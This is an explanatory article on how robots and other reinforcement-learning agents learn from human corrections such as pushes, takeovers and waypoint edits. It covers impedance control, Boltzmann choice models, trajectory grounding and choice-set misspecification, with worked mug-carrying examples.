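# Learning from human corrections in reinforcement learning

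## What a correction is and the terms needed to follow it

Learning from human corrections is a branch of machine learning in which a person changes something an automated agent has done or is about to do, and the agent uses the change to behave differently afterwards. The person may push a robot's arm, take over its controls, name a better action or rewrite a language model's sentence. The subject is part of reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn behaviour from rewards. Within that field it belongs to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where people's judgements replace a reward written by an engineer. Hand-written rewards are hard to get right, and agents often score well on them without doing what the engineer wanted. Early RLHF work mostly asked people which of two behaviours they preferred. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement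 Learning from Human Feedback*, count corrections among the kinds of feedback that RLHF has since added.

Much of the robotics literature uses the same simple example. A robot arm takes a coffee mug from the top of a cabinet and carries it down to a table where a person is sitting. It carries the mug too far above the table for the person's liking, so they push the arm down. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) use this example to argue against the standard engineering response, which treats the push as a disturbance. Under impedance control, the most common scheme for robots that touch people, the arm gives way like a damped spring and returns to its planned path once the person lets go. The path is still too high, so the person has to push again. Losey and colleagues reason that people who push on purpose do so because the plan is wrong, so the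 push is evidence about what a right plan would be.

### States, policies and rewards

The state is the situation at one moment, which for the arm is the position and velocity of every joint. An action is what the agent does in a state, here the torques it commands at its joints. The person's push adds torques too, and the arm's motion depends on the sum of both. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. It can give a single action or probabilities over several. Following the policy from cabinet to table produces a trajectory, the full sequence of states and actions. A segment is a short stretch of a trajectory, such as the two seconds the mug spends over the middle of the table.

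The reward is a number for how good it is to take a given action in a given state. Losey and colleagues build theirs from features, which are measured properties of the motion, such as the mug's height above the table or how upright it is. They scale each feature to lie between 0 and 1, multiply it by a weight and add up the results. The weights express what the person cares about, so a large negative weight on height makes high paths unattractive. They also subtract a penalty for the force the person applies, since people would rather have the mug carried properly without having to push anything. Adding up the rewards along a trajectory gives its return, usually with later steps counting for less through a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

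R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

A value function estimates the future return from a state or from an action taken in that state. This estimate can differ sharply from the immediate reward. Lifting the mug over a lamp lowers the immediate reward because the mug goes higher, but the action has a high value if the alternative is a collision.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer supplies the reward, and the agent searches for the policy with the highest expected return. In the mug example, the right weights exist only in the person's head. The agent instead uses a reward model, a learned function that scores behaviour by how much the person appears to want it. Corrections are one source of data for fitting such a model.

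### Better, but not necessarily best

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, give a compact definition. Take a segment ξ of the agent's behaviour. A correction is a change Δξ to that segment such that

ξ + Δξ ≻ ξ

where ≻ means "preferred to". In terms of reward, the corrected segment must score at least as high as the original one: r(ξ + Δξ) ≥ r(ξ). The definition covers implicit corrections such as a push as well as explicit ones, where the person names a better action.

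Suppose the arm carries the mug 40 centimetres above the table, the person pushes it down to 25, and their preferred height is 10. By pushing, the person indicates only that 25 is better than 40, not that 25 is ideal or even good. The inequality also doesn't identify what made the new segment better. If the push tilted the mug a little as well, one correction cannot show whether the improvement came from the change in height, the change in tilt, or both.

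In *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement*, Jain, Wojcik and colleagues (2013) had already taken the same approach with whole trajectories, asking the user only for a path slightly better than the one the robot proposed. They ask for so little because moving one bad waypoint is far easier than demonstrating an ideal motion on an arm with many joints, which requires specifying the hand's position and the whole arm's configuration at every instant, consistently in space and time. They compare this to web search, where few users could list the best pages for a query but most can click on a result that is better than the top one.

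To study how quickly a robot can learn from slight improvements, Jain and colleagues measure corrections as a fraction α of the possible improvement. If the robot's path scores 4 on the person's private scale and the best possible path scores 10, then α = 1/3 requires the corrected path to score at least 6 on average. A slack term accounts for corrections that fall short of this. For reward functions that are weighted sums of features, they show that the robot's average shortfall from the best path shrinks at the same asymptotic rate as it would with optimal demonstrations. A smaller α slows learning but does not change this long-run rate.

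In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) distinguish two readings of a push. An "improvement" matches the definition above and compares the new path only with the original. A "correction" makes the stronger assumption that the person chose the best of all the pushes available. On that reading, the push to 25 centimetres implies that 10 would have been worse, which is false in the example. Perhaps the arm was stiff and the person gave up early. The stronger assumption yields more information from each push, but it gives the wrong lesson whenever the person stops short. Jeon and colleagues also warn that a mistaken guess about the alternatives can make the inferred reward worse.

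### Other ways of giving feedback

Kaufmann and colleagues call the person's involvement in a correction co-generative, because the person both observes behaviour and produces it. Each of the four other common kinds of feedback lacks one of the two. Correcting takes more effort than watching and judging but less than performing the task from scratch, and it focuses that effort where the agent goes wrong.

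In a demonstration, the person guides the passive arm through the whole carrying motion, from cabinet to table, regardless of what the arm did before. Researchers usually assume that no other trajectory has a higher reward, so r(demonstration) ≥ r(ξ) for every possible trajectory ξ.

In a comparison, the person watches two finished carries, one high and one low, and picks the one they prefer. Their choice gives an inequality of the same form as a correction does, but the agent produced both paths, so the person cannot introduce a new one.

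To give a rating, the person watches a single carry and scores it, for example, 4 out of 10. The score doesn't show what a 7 would look like, and it is useful only if the person applies the scale consistently across carries.

A person gives a stop signal by hitting the off switch while the mug is in the air. Jeon and colleagues treat this as a preference for the arm staying where it is over finishing its plan. The signal is evidence against the plan, but it doesn't indicate a better height.

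*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) notes that corrections often cover a few steps, whereas a demonstration covers an entire episode. It classifies corrections as relative feedback because they refer directly to behaviour the person has seen. The person still has to imagine how the task would go if the agent acted otherwise.

Kaufmann and colleagues use "correction" only for a change made after the agent has finished, and call a change made while it is acting an "intervention". Roboticists often use "correction" for both. The push on the arm, for example, is a correction in Losey and colleagues' sense, even though it happens mid-motion. A change made afterwards can be compared with the original segment, which is on record, but an interruption prevents the rest of the segment from happening, so anyone making the comparison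 has to estimate what the agent would have done.

### A model of imperfect choice

An inequality such as r(corrected) ≥ r(original) leaves no room for error, and people do make errors. They misjudge distances, push too hard or change their minds. Most methods therefore replace the inequality with a probability. Jeon and colleagues describe every kind of feedback above as a choice from a set of options, the choice set, even when nobody laid the options out. The probability that the person picks option c is

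P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

where the sum runs over all options c′ in the choice set and r(c) is the reward of the behaviour that the option stands for. (The rule linking an act such as a push to a behaviour is its grounding.) This is the Boltzmann choice model. Better options are exponentially more likely, and the rationality coefficient β sets how strongly reward governs the choice. At β = 0 the person picks at random; as β grows without limit they always pick the best option, and the strict inequality returns. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula by supposing that the person's choices fall short of the best by some fixed amount on average and assuming nothing further about them. A larger shortfall means a smaller β.

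With only two options, A and B, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model, which goes back to a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry on paired comparisons:

P(A ≻ B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (r(A) − r(B))))

If the lower carry has reward 2, the higher carry has reward 1, and β is 1, the probability of choosing the lower carry is e² / (e² + e¹), or about 7.39 / 10.11, which is 73%. Under this model, the person would choose the worse option roughly one time in four. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so rewards of 102 and 101 would also give 73%. Choices like this can therefore show how much more the person values one behaviour than another, but not the absolute reward of either.

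The robot learns by using the model to infer rewards from the person's choices. Suppose it starts with two equally likely hypotheses: either the lower carry is worth 2 and the higher one 1, or the reverse. The person would choose the lower carry with probability 73% under the first hypothesis and 27% under the second. If they choose it, then by Bayes' rule the probability that they like low paths rises from 50% to 73%. A second, independent choice of the lower carry would raise it to about 88%.

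A model built for choices between displayed options may not fit a correction well, since the person made one of the options by hand and may have done so clumsily. *POLAR* (2022), a framework for preference learning in robotics, treats a user's suggested action as preferred to the robot's own, but its documentation recommends a higher noise setting for suggestions than for ordinary comparisons, with exoskeleton users as the example. A higher noise setting corresponds to a lower β in the formula above.

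The choice set also limits what a robot can learn from a correction. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a small grid world in which a robot walks to a goal past a rug. A correction there reveals something about the rug but not about the goal, because every path the person could have pushed the robot onto ends at the goal. Similarly, if every available mid-air push leaves the mug on the same spot on the table, none of them shows how much the person cares about where it lands.

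### From the correction to the agent

Some methods don't use a reward. Behaviour cloning uses supervised learning to train a policy to assign a high probability to the action a person took in each recorded state. For the mug, each moment of the corrected path becomes one training example. The approach is simple, but it treats the recorded action as the right answer. Kaufmann and colleagues note that methods which learn from demonstrations need good ones and struggle to outperform the demonstrator. The problem is even clearer with corrections, because the person indicated only that the new path was better than the old one. A cloned policy would aim for 25 centimetres, and the training data would not include the fact that 40 was worse.

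A correction can therefore change the agent in two ways. The agent can treat it as evidence about the reward, then plan or train against the revised reward. Losey and colleagues prefer this to directly reshaping the planned path, because an arm that has learned to stay close to one table will also stay close to the next. Alternatively, the agent can use the corrected actions to update its policy directly. This avoids having to infer a reward, but ties what the agent learns more closely to the situations in which the person stepped in.

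## How corrections are collected

Pushing a robot arm supplies forces, taking over its controls supplies a stream of commands, and tapping a joystick supplies little more than a direction. Metz and colleagues divide each piece of feedback into a target, a measurement and a translation. The target is the stretch of behaviour the feedback concerns. The measurement is whatever the interface records from the person, and the translation converts it into a signal that can update a reward model. Researchers can revise the translation years later, but only using what the interface recorded at the time.

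### Pushing a compliant arm

Before a robot can learn from a push, its arm has to give way safely. Losey and colleagues describe two simple designs at opposite extremes. In one, the arm follows its plan whatever the person does. In the other, it stops at the first touch and goes slack, so the person can place it anywhere but has to do all the moving. Impedance control is a compromise between the two, in which a virtual spring and damper connect the arm to its planned position.

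The controller repeats a short cycle many times a second. It reads the joint angles q and joint speeds q̇, looks up the angles qᵣ and speeds q̇ᵣ that the plan prescribes for that moment, and commands the torque

u = K(qᵣ − q) + B(q̇ᵣ − q̇)

The stiffness K sets the strength of the spring, which pulls the arm towards its planned position. The damping B, like a car's shock absorber, opposes any difference from the planned speed, so the arm settles back onto its path after a push instead of bouncing around it.

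This worked example covers only the mug's height. The arm has a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre, and its motors already cancel its weight. The plan keeps the mug at 40 centimetres, but the person presses down with 15 newtons, about the weight of a full 1.5-litre bottle. The arm sinks until the spring pushes back equally hard, which lowers the mug by 15 centimetres to a height of 25 centimetres. If an engineer doubles the stiffness, the same push lowers the mug by only 7.5 centimetres.

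The robot can use the same relation to measure the push. If the arm is at rest 15 centimetres below its plan, something must be pressing on it with 15 newtons. While the arm is moving, damping and inertia also matter, and the full equation is

M(q̈ − q̈ᵣ) + B(q̇ − q̇ᵣ) + K(q − qᵣ) = uₕ

where M is the inertia, q̈ the joint acceleration and uₕ the torque from the person. The engineer chooses M, B and K, and the robot has its plan and its own motion on record, so it can solve for uₕ. Arms with torque sensors in their joints can measure it more directly. Both methods need a good model of the load, since a mug that is fuller than expected drags the arm down much as a hand would.

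The person can't see the arm's planned path unless the system shows a preview, but they can feel the arm's spring-like pull toward it. Losey and colleagues therefore recompute the whole path from start to goal after a push, even though replanning from the arm's current position would take less computation. If the robot constantly replanned from its current position, the person would feel no resistance and couldn't easily tell whether it needed another push.

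Losey and colleagues measured the effort of physically correcting a robot arm by recording how much force people applied and how long they touched it. Ten people corrected a seven-jointed arm in three 15-second cup-carrying tasks, once with plain impedance control and once with a version that learned from each push. Learning significantly reduced both force and contact time, so the effort depends on the learning algorithm as well as the interface. However, the researchers had shown participants the desired path in advance and told them to reach it with as little interaction as possible, so the measurements leave out the work of noticing a fault and deciding what would be better. None of the ten had used this robot before, but all had technical backgrounds, as did eleven of the twelve participants in a follow-up study. The results are therefore weak evidence of how an untrained person at home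 would fare.

### Ranked lists, hand-moved arms and waypoints

People can also correct a plan before the robot carries it out. In *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016) built three interfaces for this, using a Baxter robot for grocery checkout and a PR2 robot for household chores. An untrained robot's first plans can be far from what the user wants, so users watched the plans in a simulator before deciding how to respond.

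In re-ranking, the robot samples many paths, scores them with its current reward estimate and displays the best ones on a touch screen. The user watches them in order and taps the first one that is better than the top-ranked path. The system records the old top path and the user's choice, which is close to an ordinary comparison because the robot generated both paths. Re-ranking also depends on the quality of the list. In tests on grocery tasks, the robot needed fewer rounds of feedback when the user chose from its top-ranked paths than when the user picked the best of five random ones.

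The second interface lets the user move the arm by hand. When someone grips Baxter's wrist, the robot switches to "zero-G" mode, in which the motors cancel the arm's weight and nothing pulls it back to the plan. This corresponds to zero stiffness in the impedance equation. If the robot plans to carry a knife too close to a vase of flowers, the user takes the arm to the bad waypoint and moves it away from the vase. The system records the new arm configuration at that waypoint, and how hard the user pushed doesn't matter. Jain and colleagues recommend correcting by hand at the start of training, when every path on the list may be bad, and later to fix a small error in an otherwise good path.

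The PR2's hardware doesn't allow zero-G feedback, so its users moved the waypoint by dragging markers in a 3D viewer called Rviz. This serves the same purpose, but users found it harder to adjust an arm in the simulator than to move a real one. The researchers had only two people train the PR2 because the interface required experience with Rviz, which both already had.

Five undergraduates trained Baxter on ten tasks of increasing difficulty, giving feedback on each until they were satisfied with the top-ranked path. On average, a task took 5.5 minutes, with about three re-rankings and two hand corrections. The slowest user averaged 7.8 minutes per task, which Jain and colleagues attribute to strict preferences and some early trouble with the system. Users' average ratings of the paths they had taught ranged from 3.0 to 4.4 out of 5.

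People re-ranked more often than they moved waypoints by hand, so Jain and colleagues suspect that re-ranking is easier. But the counts aren't enough to show this, since one moved waypoint may achieve as much as several re-rankings, and the reported times combine both methods. The researchers also found that people relied more on moving waypoints as the tasks got harder, probably because they could fix the faulty waypoint precisely.

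### Taking over the controls

In a takeover, the person watches the robot directly or through a camera, presses a button and steers it with a joystick, a handheld controller or a second arm that the robot copies. Some systems blend the person's commands with the robot's instead of handing over control completely. The log contains every state and command during the takeover, and the times when the takeover began and ended.

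These commands need little interpretation because they are the same kind of action that the robot's policy produces. But the operator has to watch constantly to notice trouble in time, and an arm moving at 40 centimetres per second travels another 20 centimetres during a half-second reaction. The operator also has to steer well enough to improve on the robot, often with a limited view and no sense of touch. Kaufmann and colleagues restrict their survey to methods that don't need a person present continuously, which they consider key to practicality and efficiency. Live takeover doesn't meet that standard, although one operator might supervise several robots if each rarely needs help.

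The policy can keep running in the background during a takeover, so that the log stores the action it would have taken in each state. These actions don't show how the policy would have continued without the takeover, because the operator changes which states it sees. After an operator lowers a mug, for example, the policy proposes actions from states it might never have reached by itself.

### Giving a direction by key or joystick

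A person can indicate which way to change an action without taking control. They watch a robot arm holding a mug and press a key for "lower", and the system records the state, the time and the direction. This correction is relative, so the designer has to decide how much distance each press represents. If each press means 5 centimetres, three presses lower the mug from 40 centimetres to 25. With a joystick, the designer can also use the tilt of the stick to set the distance.

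A person correcting a robot arm with key presses needs almost no strength and doesn't have to know how to move seven joints together. Matching keys to actions is difficult, though. Two keys are enough to control height, but a full arm motion has many dimensions, and "left" is ambiguous when the person is facing the robot. Timing is also a problem, because the person is usually responding to something the arm did a moment before the key press.

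### Correcting a replay

Correcting a recording of the agent removes the time pressure of correcting it as it acts. In the simplest version, the interface pauses the recording at one state, shows the action the agent took, and prompts the person to name a better one. It then saves the state, the original action and the replacement.

Asking a person for the correct action works best when there are only a few actions to choose from. In a grid world, they can click an arrow, but nobody can name good torques for an arm's seven joints from a picture. Metz and colleagues point out that a household robot's actions can also be high-level, such as moving to a location or placing an object, which a person could reasonably name. A still image also doesn't show speed, so the interface should play the moments before the pause.

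A person can instead redo a whole segment, controlling the agent from the start after the environment is reset. Unlike a takeover, this produces two complete segments that begin in the same state, so the outcome of the original is known. In a simulator that can save and restore its state, the reset takes one command. With a real robot, someone has to put the objects back in place and may have to clean up spills. The person also needs enough skill to perform the segment, which makes this nearly as demanding as giving a demonstration. Some researchers instead let people correct a robot by moving objects in the scene, which doesn't require controlling the robot.

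### Annotation tools

Collecting feedback from many people requires software that selects clips of an agent's behaviour, shows them and stores the answers in a consistent format. *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) presents a web platform that does this. A sampler picks the clips, an annotator responds in a browser, and a translator converts the response to a standard label and stores it in a shared database. The agent can keep training while annotators work.

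The platform supports five types of feedback, none of which is a correction in the sense of replacing the agent's behaviour:

- For comparative feedback, the annotator says which of two segments is better, or that they are equal.
- For attribute feedback, they compare two segments on several named qualities, such as speed and stride length.
- For evaluative feedback, they give one segment a rating, such as good, average or bad.
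- For visual feedback, they mark the objects in an image that matter for the task.
- For keypoint feedback, they mark the important moments in a segment, such as picking up a key.

Comparisons were the only type of feedback that Yuan and colleagues collected on a large scale. They paid about 100 people, none with experience in reinforcement learning or robotics, and gathered 2,000 comparisons for each of five Atari games, among other tasks. They also ran smaller experiments with attribute and keypoint feedback.

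As a quality check, the researchers compared crowdworkers' labels for a simulated left turn in traffic with expert labels. Accuracy improved when workers saw five annotated examples with explanations. It improved again, reaching 98% agreement with the experts, when the researchers discarded labels from anyone who fell below an accuracy threshold on a set of expert-checked examples. Part of the gain therefore came from removing weak annotators. The check gives some evidence that non-experts can judge a drive, but it didn't test the separate skill of taking the wheel and driving the turn better.

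In 2023, Metz, Lindner and colleagues released RLHF-Blender, a configurable interface for studying different kinds of human feedback. Yuan and colleagues, who built an alternative tool, wrote early in RLHF-Blender's development that it did not scale well to more environments and had not yet undergone a user study.

Adding corrections to such a platform would require a running simulator that can return to the exact state in a clip, so that an annotator can redo the segment. Annotators who only compare recorded clips don't need access to the environment that produced them.

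### What to record

Suppose the person pushes the mug down 3.2 seconds into the carry and lets go 0.8 seconds later. A complete log record would look like this:

| Field | Value in the mug example | What later methods need it for |
|---|---|---|
| State | Joint angles and speeds throughout the push, and the positions of the mug, table and person | All uses |
| Original plan | The remaining waypoints, all at 40 cm | Comparisons and reward updates |
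| Onset time | 3.2 s after the start | Inference from timing, and aligning the two paths |
| Duration | 0.8 s | Cutting matching segments and marking when the person was acting |
| Replacement | The push torques at each time step, and the path down to 25 cm | All uses |

Behaviour cloning needs the fewest logged fields, only the states during the correction and the person's actions in them. Methods that combine corrections with reinforcement learning also need the state that followed each action and a label showing whether the person or the policy chose that action. Methods that make inferences from the timing of corrections also need a record of the periods without corrections, because a log of corrections alone doesn't show how long the person watched without objecting.

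Reward learning depends on the original plan as well as the correction. Losey and colleagues and Jain and colleagues both adjust the reward according to the difference in features between the original and corrected paths. In the mug example, height falls by 15 centimetres, which is evidence that the person prefers lower paths. If the log contains only the new path at 25 centimetres, this correction looks the same as one from a person who prefers higher paths and raised the mug from 10 centimetres. A text editor avoids the problem if it keeps both the model's draft and the user's revision.

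Engineers can't reliably reconstruct a missing plan later. The planner that Jain and colleagues used adds randomness to produce a variety of paths, so running it again may give a different one. In Losey and colleagues' system, each push changes the reward weights and therefore the plan, so a second push corrects a different path from the first. Recreating the original plan would require the exact software, weights, scene and random seed from that moment, so it is simpler to store the waypoints.

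Keeping the raw torques alongside the path is also useful. The hand touched the arm for only 0.8 seconds, and the path during that time is not enough to determine what the person wanted for the rest of the carry. Inferring that requires assumptions about how a brief force should change a longer motion. With the raw torques, researchers can test other assumptions without asking anyone to push the arm again.

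## How a push on a robot is turned into a choice between trajectories

A push lasts a fraction of a second, but a reward model scores trajectories. If a person presses down on a mug the robot is holding with 15 newtons for 0.8 seconds, a reward based on the mug's height and tilt can't score the force itself. The robot has to work out which trajectory the push represents and which other trajectories to compare it with.

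Jeon and colleagues give a general recipe for this, called reward-rational choice. For each kind of feedback, the designer specifies a choice set and a grounding that turns each option into robot behaviour. The Boltzmann formula then gives the probability that the person picks each option under a given reward function. When a person compares two clips, both parts are obvious, because the options are the clips and each clip is already a trajectory. An instruction such as "avoid the rug" stands for every path that stays off the rug, all equally likely. A push is harder because nobody has listed the other pushes the person might have made, and a push isn't a trajectory, so the designer has to supply both the choice set and the grounding.

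### From one pushed point to a whole path

Write the robot's planned path ξ_R as a list of waypoints, and let Δq be the displacement that the push causes at time t. Jeon and colleagues ground the push in the path ξ that solves

minimise ‖ξ − ξ_R‖²_A

subject to ξ(0) = ξ_R(0), ξ(T) = ξ_R(T) and ξ(t) = ξ_R(t) + Δq

The corrected path is the one nearest to the original among all paths that keep the original start and end and pass through the pushed point. The squared distance from the original is dᵀAd, where d is the list of displacements ξ − ξ_R and the matrix A defines how distance is measured.

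If A is the identity matrix, this is the squared Euclidean distance, the sum of the squared displacements. Every waypoint that moves adds to the sum, so minimizing it moves only the pushed waypoint. The main alternative is a finite-difference matrix, with 2 on the diagonal and −1 beside it. This gives the sum of squared differences between neighbouring displacements, so a waypoint can move while adding little to the sum as long as its neighbours move with it. Roboticists call this the velocity norm because a difference between neighbouring displacements is a change in the arm's velocity.

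Take five waypoints with the two ends fixed, and raise the middle one by 1. If its neighbours rise by a and b, the velocity cost is

a² + (1 − a)² + (1 − b)² + b²

which is smallest at a = b = 0.5.

| Displacements of the five waypoints | Euclidean cost | Velocity cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0 | 1.5 | 1 |

The inverse of A gives the same answer directly, since its middle column for the three movable waypoints is (0.5, 1, 0.5). A push of 1 on the second waypoint instead gives displacements of 0, 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, so the effect fades in a straight line towards each end.

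If five consecutive waypoints on the mug's path are all at 40 centimetres and a push lowers the middle one to 25, the velocity norm gives heights of 40, 32.5, 25, 32.5 and 40, while the Euclidean norm gives 40, 40, 25, 40 and 40. The total drop across the waypoints is 30 centimetres under the velocity norm and 15 under the Euclidean norm. A robot that adjusts its reward weights by the difference in features would therefore change its weight on height twice as much under the velocity norm, from the same push.

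The idea of letting a push bend the path ahead comes from Losey and O'Malley's *Trajectory Deformations from Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2017). They wanted to spare people from having to push repeatedly. Their robot doesn't learn a reward. It uses only the current force to bend the stretch of path between the present and a chosen later time. Losey and O'Malley fix the first two and last two waypoints of the stretch, so that position and speed match at both ends and the person feels no jolt. They assume that the person will keep applying the same force for the rest of the stretch, because earlier experiments had found that simple predictions of people's inputs worked better than complex ones. They also choose a matrix that penalises jerk, the rate of change of acceleration, because minimum-jerk curves describe human reaching movements well.

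Losey and colleagues adapted this to reward learning with the formula

ξ_h = ξ_r + μA⁻¹U_h

where ξ_h is the path they take the person to intend and ξ_r is the robot's plan. U_h holds the person's torque at the present moment and zeros at all other times. The constant μ sets how large a change a given force stands for. It is the designer's guess, and doubling it doubles the change the robot believes the person asked for.

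### Whether the bent path is what the person meant

In *Trajectory Preferences* (2013), Jain and colleagues moved only the corrected waypoint, which has the same effect as using the Euclidean norm to measure changes to the path. This is reasonable when a planner's paths have a few widely spaced waypoints, but on a smooth path with many waypoints it makes the arm jerk out to the pushed point and back, which hardly anyone would want.

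Zhang and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Extrapolated Corrections*, tested the two norms on 26 Berkeley students. The students taught a seven-jointed arm to keep a cup low, over the table and away from a laptop, by choosing a waypoint and moving the arm there by hand. They gave up to five corrections with each norm, and after each one they rated how well the robot's corrected path matched what they had in mind. The velocity norm got significantly higher ratings. It also led to better plans, clearly in one of the two table layouts but only marginally in the other. The students had all seen the same ideal path beforehand, so the study did not test how well either norm captures a person's own preferences.

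In Zhang and Dragan's simulations, the velocity norm, which spreads a correction widely along the path, sped up learning in scenes with few objects. Keeping the change local worked better in crowded scenes with many types of object, because a path bent away from one object can move towards another, and the robot then learns a preference about the second object that nobody expressed. A Gaussian kernel lets the designer tune how far a correction spreads, but the designer must still choose the width before seeing the task. Zhang and Dragan call this commitment to a single norm the biggest limitation of their method.

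Sometimes neither norm can turn a single push at the middle waypoint into the path the person wanted. Suppose they wanted the mug at 25 centimetres for the whole middle of the carry, with heights of 40, 25, 25, 25 and 40. The velocity norm comes closer to that path, and the robot would at least learn that lower is better. The mismatch is worse when a person pushes the mug sideways because they want it set down somewhere else, since the grounding fixes the end of the path in advance.

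Other preferences are hard to express with any movement of the arm. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, point out that dragging an arm away from a laptop also takes it away from the table edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture, and any of these could be the reason for the drag. They propose replaying the robot's motion unchanged while the person moves objects in the scene until the motion is acceptable. In one test, a harmless cup stood next to a laptop that the robot had to avoid. None of the models trained on arm movements learned that the laptop was the problem, while one of those trained on scene edits came close to the true preference. The researchers generated all the training examples themselves, so it is unknown whether ordinary users would find it natural to move the laptop instead of the arm.

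### One push, two choice sets

After mapping the push to a path, the robot needs a set of alternatives to compare that path with. If the robot treats the push as a "correction", the alternatives are the bent paths that every other possible push would have produced. If it treats the push as an "improvement", the only alternative is the original path.

Suppose the person likes the mug low. Pushing it down to 25 centimetres has a reward of 2, leaving it at 40 has a reward of 1, and lifting it to 55 has a reward of 0. With β = 1, the correction reading gives the downward push a probability of

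e² / (e² + e¹ + e⁰) = 7.39 / 11.11 ≈ 67%

The improvement reading leaves out the option of lifting the mug, which brings back the 73% of the earlier two-path example.

The strength of the evidence depends on how much the probability would change if the person had the opposite taste, so the lower figure doesn't mean weaker evidence. If the person likes the mug high, the three rewards are reversed, and the downward push has a probability of 9% on the correction reading and 27% on the improvement reading. A robot that starts with even odds between the two tastes therefore becomes 88% sure that the person likes low paths on the correction reading, but only 73% sure on the improvement reading. The difference comes entirely from the upward push that the person didn't make, which counts as evidence only if they could have made it and would have done so had they wanted a higher path.

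Losey and colleagues start from the correction reading, with one refinement. Their probability for an intended path rises with its reward and falls with its squared distance from the robot's plan, because larger changes take more effort. Computing it exactly would mean adding up over every path the person might have intended, which is too slow for a robot that has to respond during the push. They approximate the sum by expanding it around the robot's own plan, which leaves

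P(ξ_h) ≈ exp( R(ξ_h) − R(ξ_r) − λ‖ξ_h − ξ_r‖² )

where R is the total reward of a path and λ is the weight on effort. The other possible pushes have dropped out. Although the model begins as a choice among all pushes, what the robot learns depends only on the original path and the bent one, much as it would on the improvement reading.

Recent work also uses pairs without assuming that the person's path was the best available. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) uses 876 corrections from 120 people and pairs each corrected path with the part of the plan that the robot never carried out. One version compares the average value of the two paths. Another resamples both to 30 points and treats each point of the correction as better than the matching point of the plan. This is a stronger claim, since a good correction may begin with an awkward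 movement. For contrast, Wang and Fitzgerald also built a model in which the person picks each next state from a sampled set of equally distant ones, which is similar to the correction reading but applied step by step. The corrected-over-planned pairs were particularly effective for inferring the person's intended goal.

### Scoring the push as an action

The designer can also avoid inventing a path. Jeon and colleagues mention a variant that grounds the choice in a single action and scores it with a value function, and Losey and colleagues write it out for pushes:

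P(u_h) ∝ exp( Q(x, u_r + u_h) )

Here x is the arm's state, u_r is the robot's torque, and u_h is the person's torque. Q is the total future reward if the two torques act together now and the robot behaves ideally from then on. The choice set contains every torque the person could apply.

Suppose a lamp is in the mug's path and this is the arm's last chance to clear it. Lifting the mug reduces the immediate reward by 1 because the person likes it low, while doing nothing leads to a collision with a reward of −10. If we compare only immediate rewards, the upward push looks like a mistake, with a probability of 27% against doing nothing. The push is better by 9 when we compare values, which include the later collision, and its probability rises above 99.9%.

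If the robot is assumed to behave ideally afterwards, the same push made a second earlier would have had almost no advantage over doing nothing, because the robot would have avoided the lamp by itself. But real people push early because they don't expect the robot to correct itself.

Losey and colleagues gave up this version because it required too much computation. Each candidate set of reward weights has its own value function, and finding it means solving a planning problem over all the arm's joint positions and speeds. The robot would have to do this for many candidates within milliseconds. Comparing two complete paths instead requires only adding up the features of each.

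### When the robot guesses the choice set wrong

Suppose the person who lowered the mug from 40 centimetres to 25 can't push any further, because the arm is stiff and they are reaching from a chair. Their only real options are 40 and 25, but the robot assumes they could also have chosen 10. It considers two hypotheses, equally likely at first, and β is again 1.

| What the person wants | Rewards at 10, 25 and 40 cm | Probability of choosing 25 from all three | Probability of choosing 25 over 40 |
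|---|---|---|---|
| The mug at 10 cm | 2, 1, 0 | 24% | 73% |
| The mug at 25 cm | 1, 2, 1 | 58% | 73% |

With the larger set, the robot becomes 70% sure that the person wants 25 centimetres. If they actually want 10, it has mistaken a limit on their strength for a preference. With only the two real options, the push fits both hypotheses equally well, and the robot stays undecided. An effort penalty helps a little. If the penalty is 0.5 for moving the mug 15 centimetres and 2 for moving it 30, the robot's confidence in the wrong answer falls from 70% to 57%. But the penalty describes an average person's effort, and this person couldn't reach 10 centimetres however hard they pushed.

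The error can also make the robot learn the opposite of what the person wants. *I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) describes someone using a joystick to steer an assistive arm that is carrying a cup of coffee. They try to keep the cup upright but can't avoid spilling at least 75% of the coffee. Suppose the robot assumes they could have spilled 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, with rewards of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 if they want to keep the coffee and the reverse if they want to spill it. After one demonstration in which they spill 75%, the robot assigns an 88% probability to their wanting to spill it, and after a second, identical demonstration, 98%. If the robot had considered only the options the person really had, spilling 75% or 100%, it would have assigned a 73% probability to their wanting to keep the coffee after the first demonstration.

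Jonnavittula and Losey therefore recommend underestimating what people can do. They prove that, when the person is perfectly rational, a robot that assumes too many options becomes overconfident and can settle on the wrong reward. A robot that assumes too few learns too slowly. If it assumes only one, it learns nothing, because the person would choose that option with a probability of 100% under every reward. The improvement reading assumes two options, one more than this minimum.

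Jonnavittula and Losey's method builds a choice set from what the person did, adding versions with small random errors, fewer joystick commands or commands held steady for longer. In a study, ten students each demonstrated three tasks that the controls prevented them from doing properly. The robot inferred the intended rewards more accurately with this method than when it assumed they could give any demonstration. Waiting for people to reveal their limits is impractical because they are trying to show good behaviour. In one example from the paper, a person who can either tilt a cup or flip it over has at most a 29% chance of flipping it at least once in 50 demonstrations.

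Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, advise the opposite, assuming a large set of options. They simulated people demonstrating routes past lava in small grid worlds and measured regret, the reward a robot lost by assuming the wrong options instead of the right ones. When the best route was unavailable to the person but the robot's set included everything the person could do, regret averaged 0.23. When the best route was still unavailable and the robot's set left out some of the person's real options, regret averaged 2.06, with one case near 25. In the worst cases, the person's pick was the worst route in the robot's set, so the robot inferred that the person liked long routes through lava.

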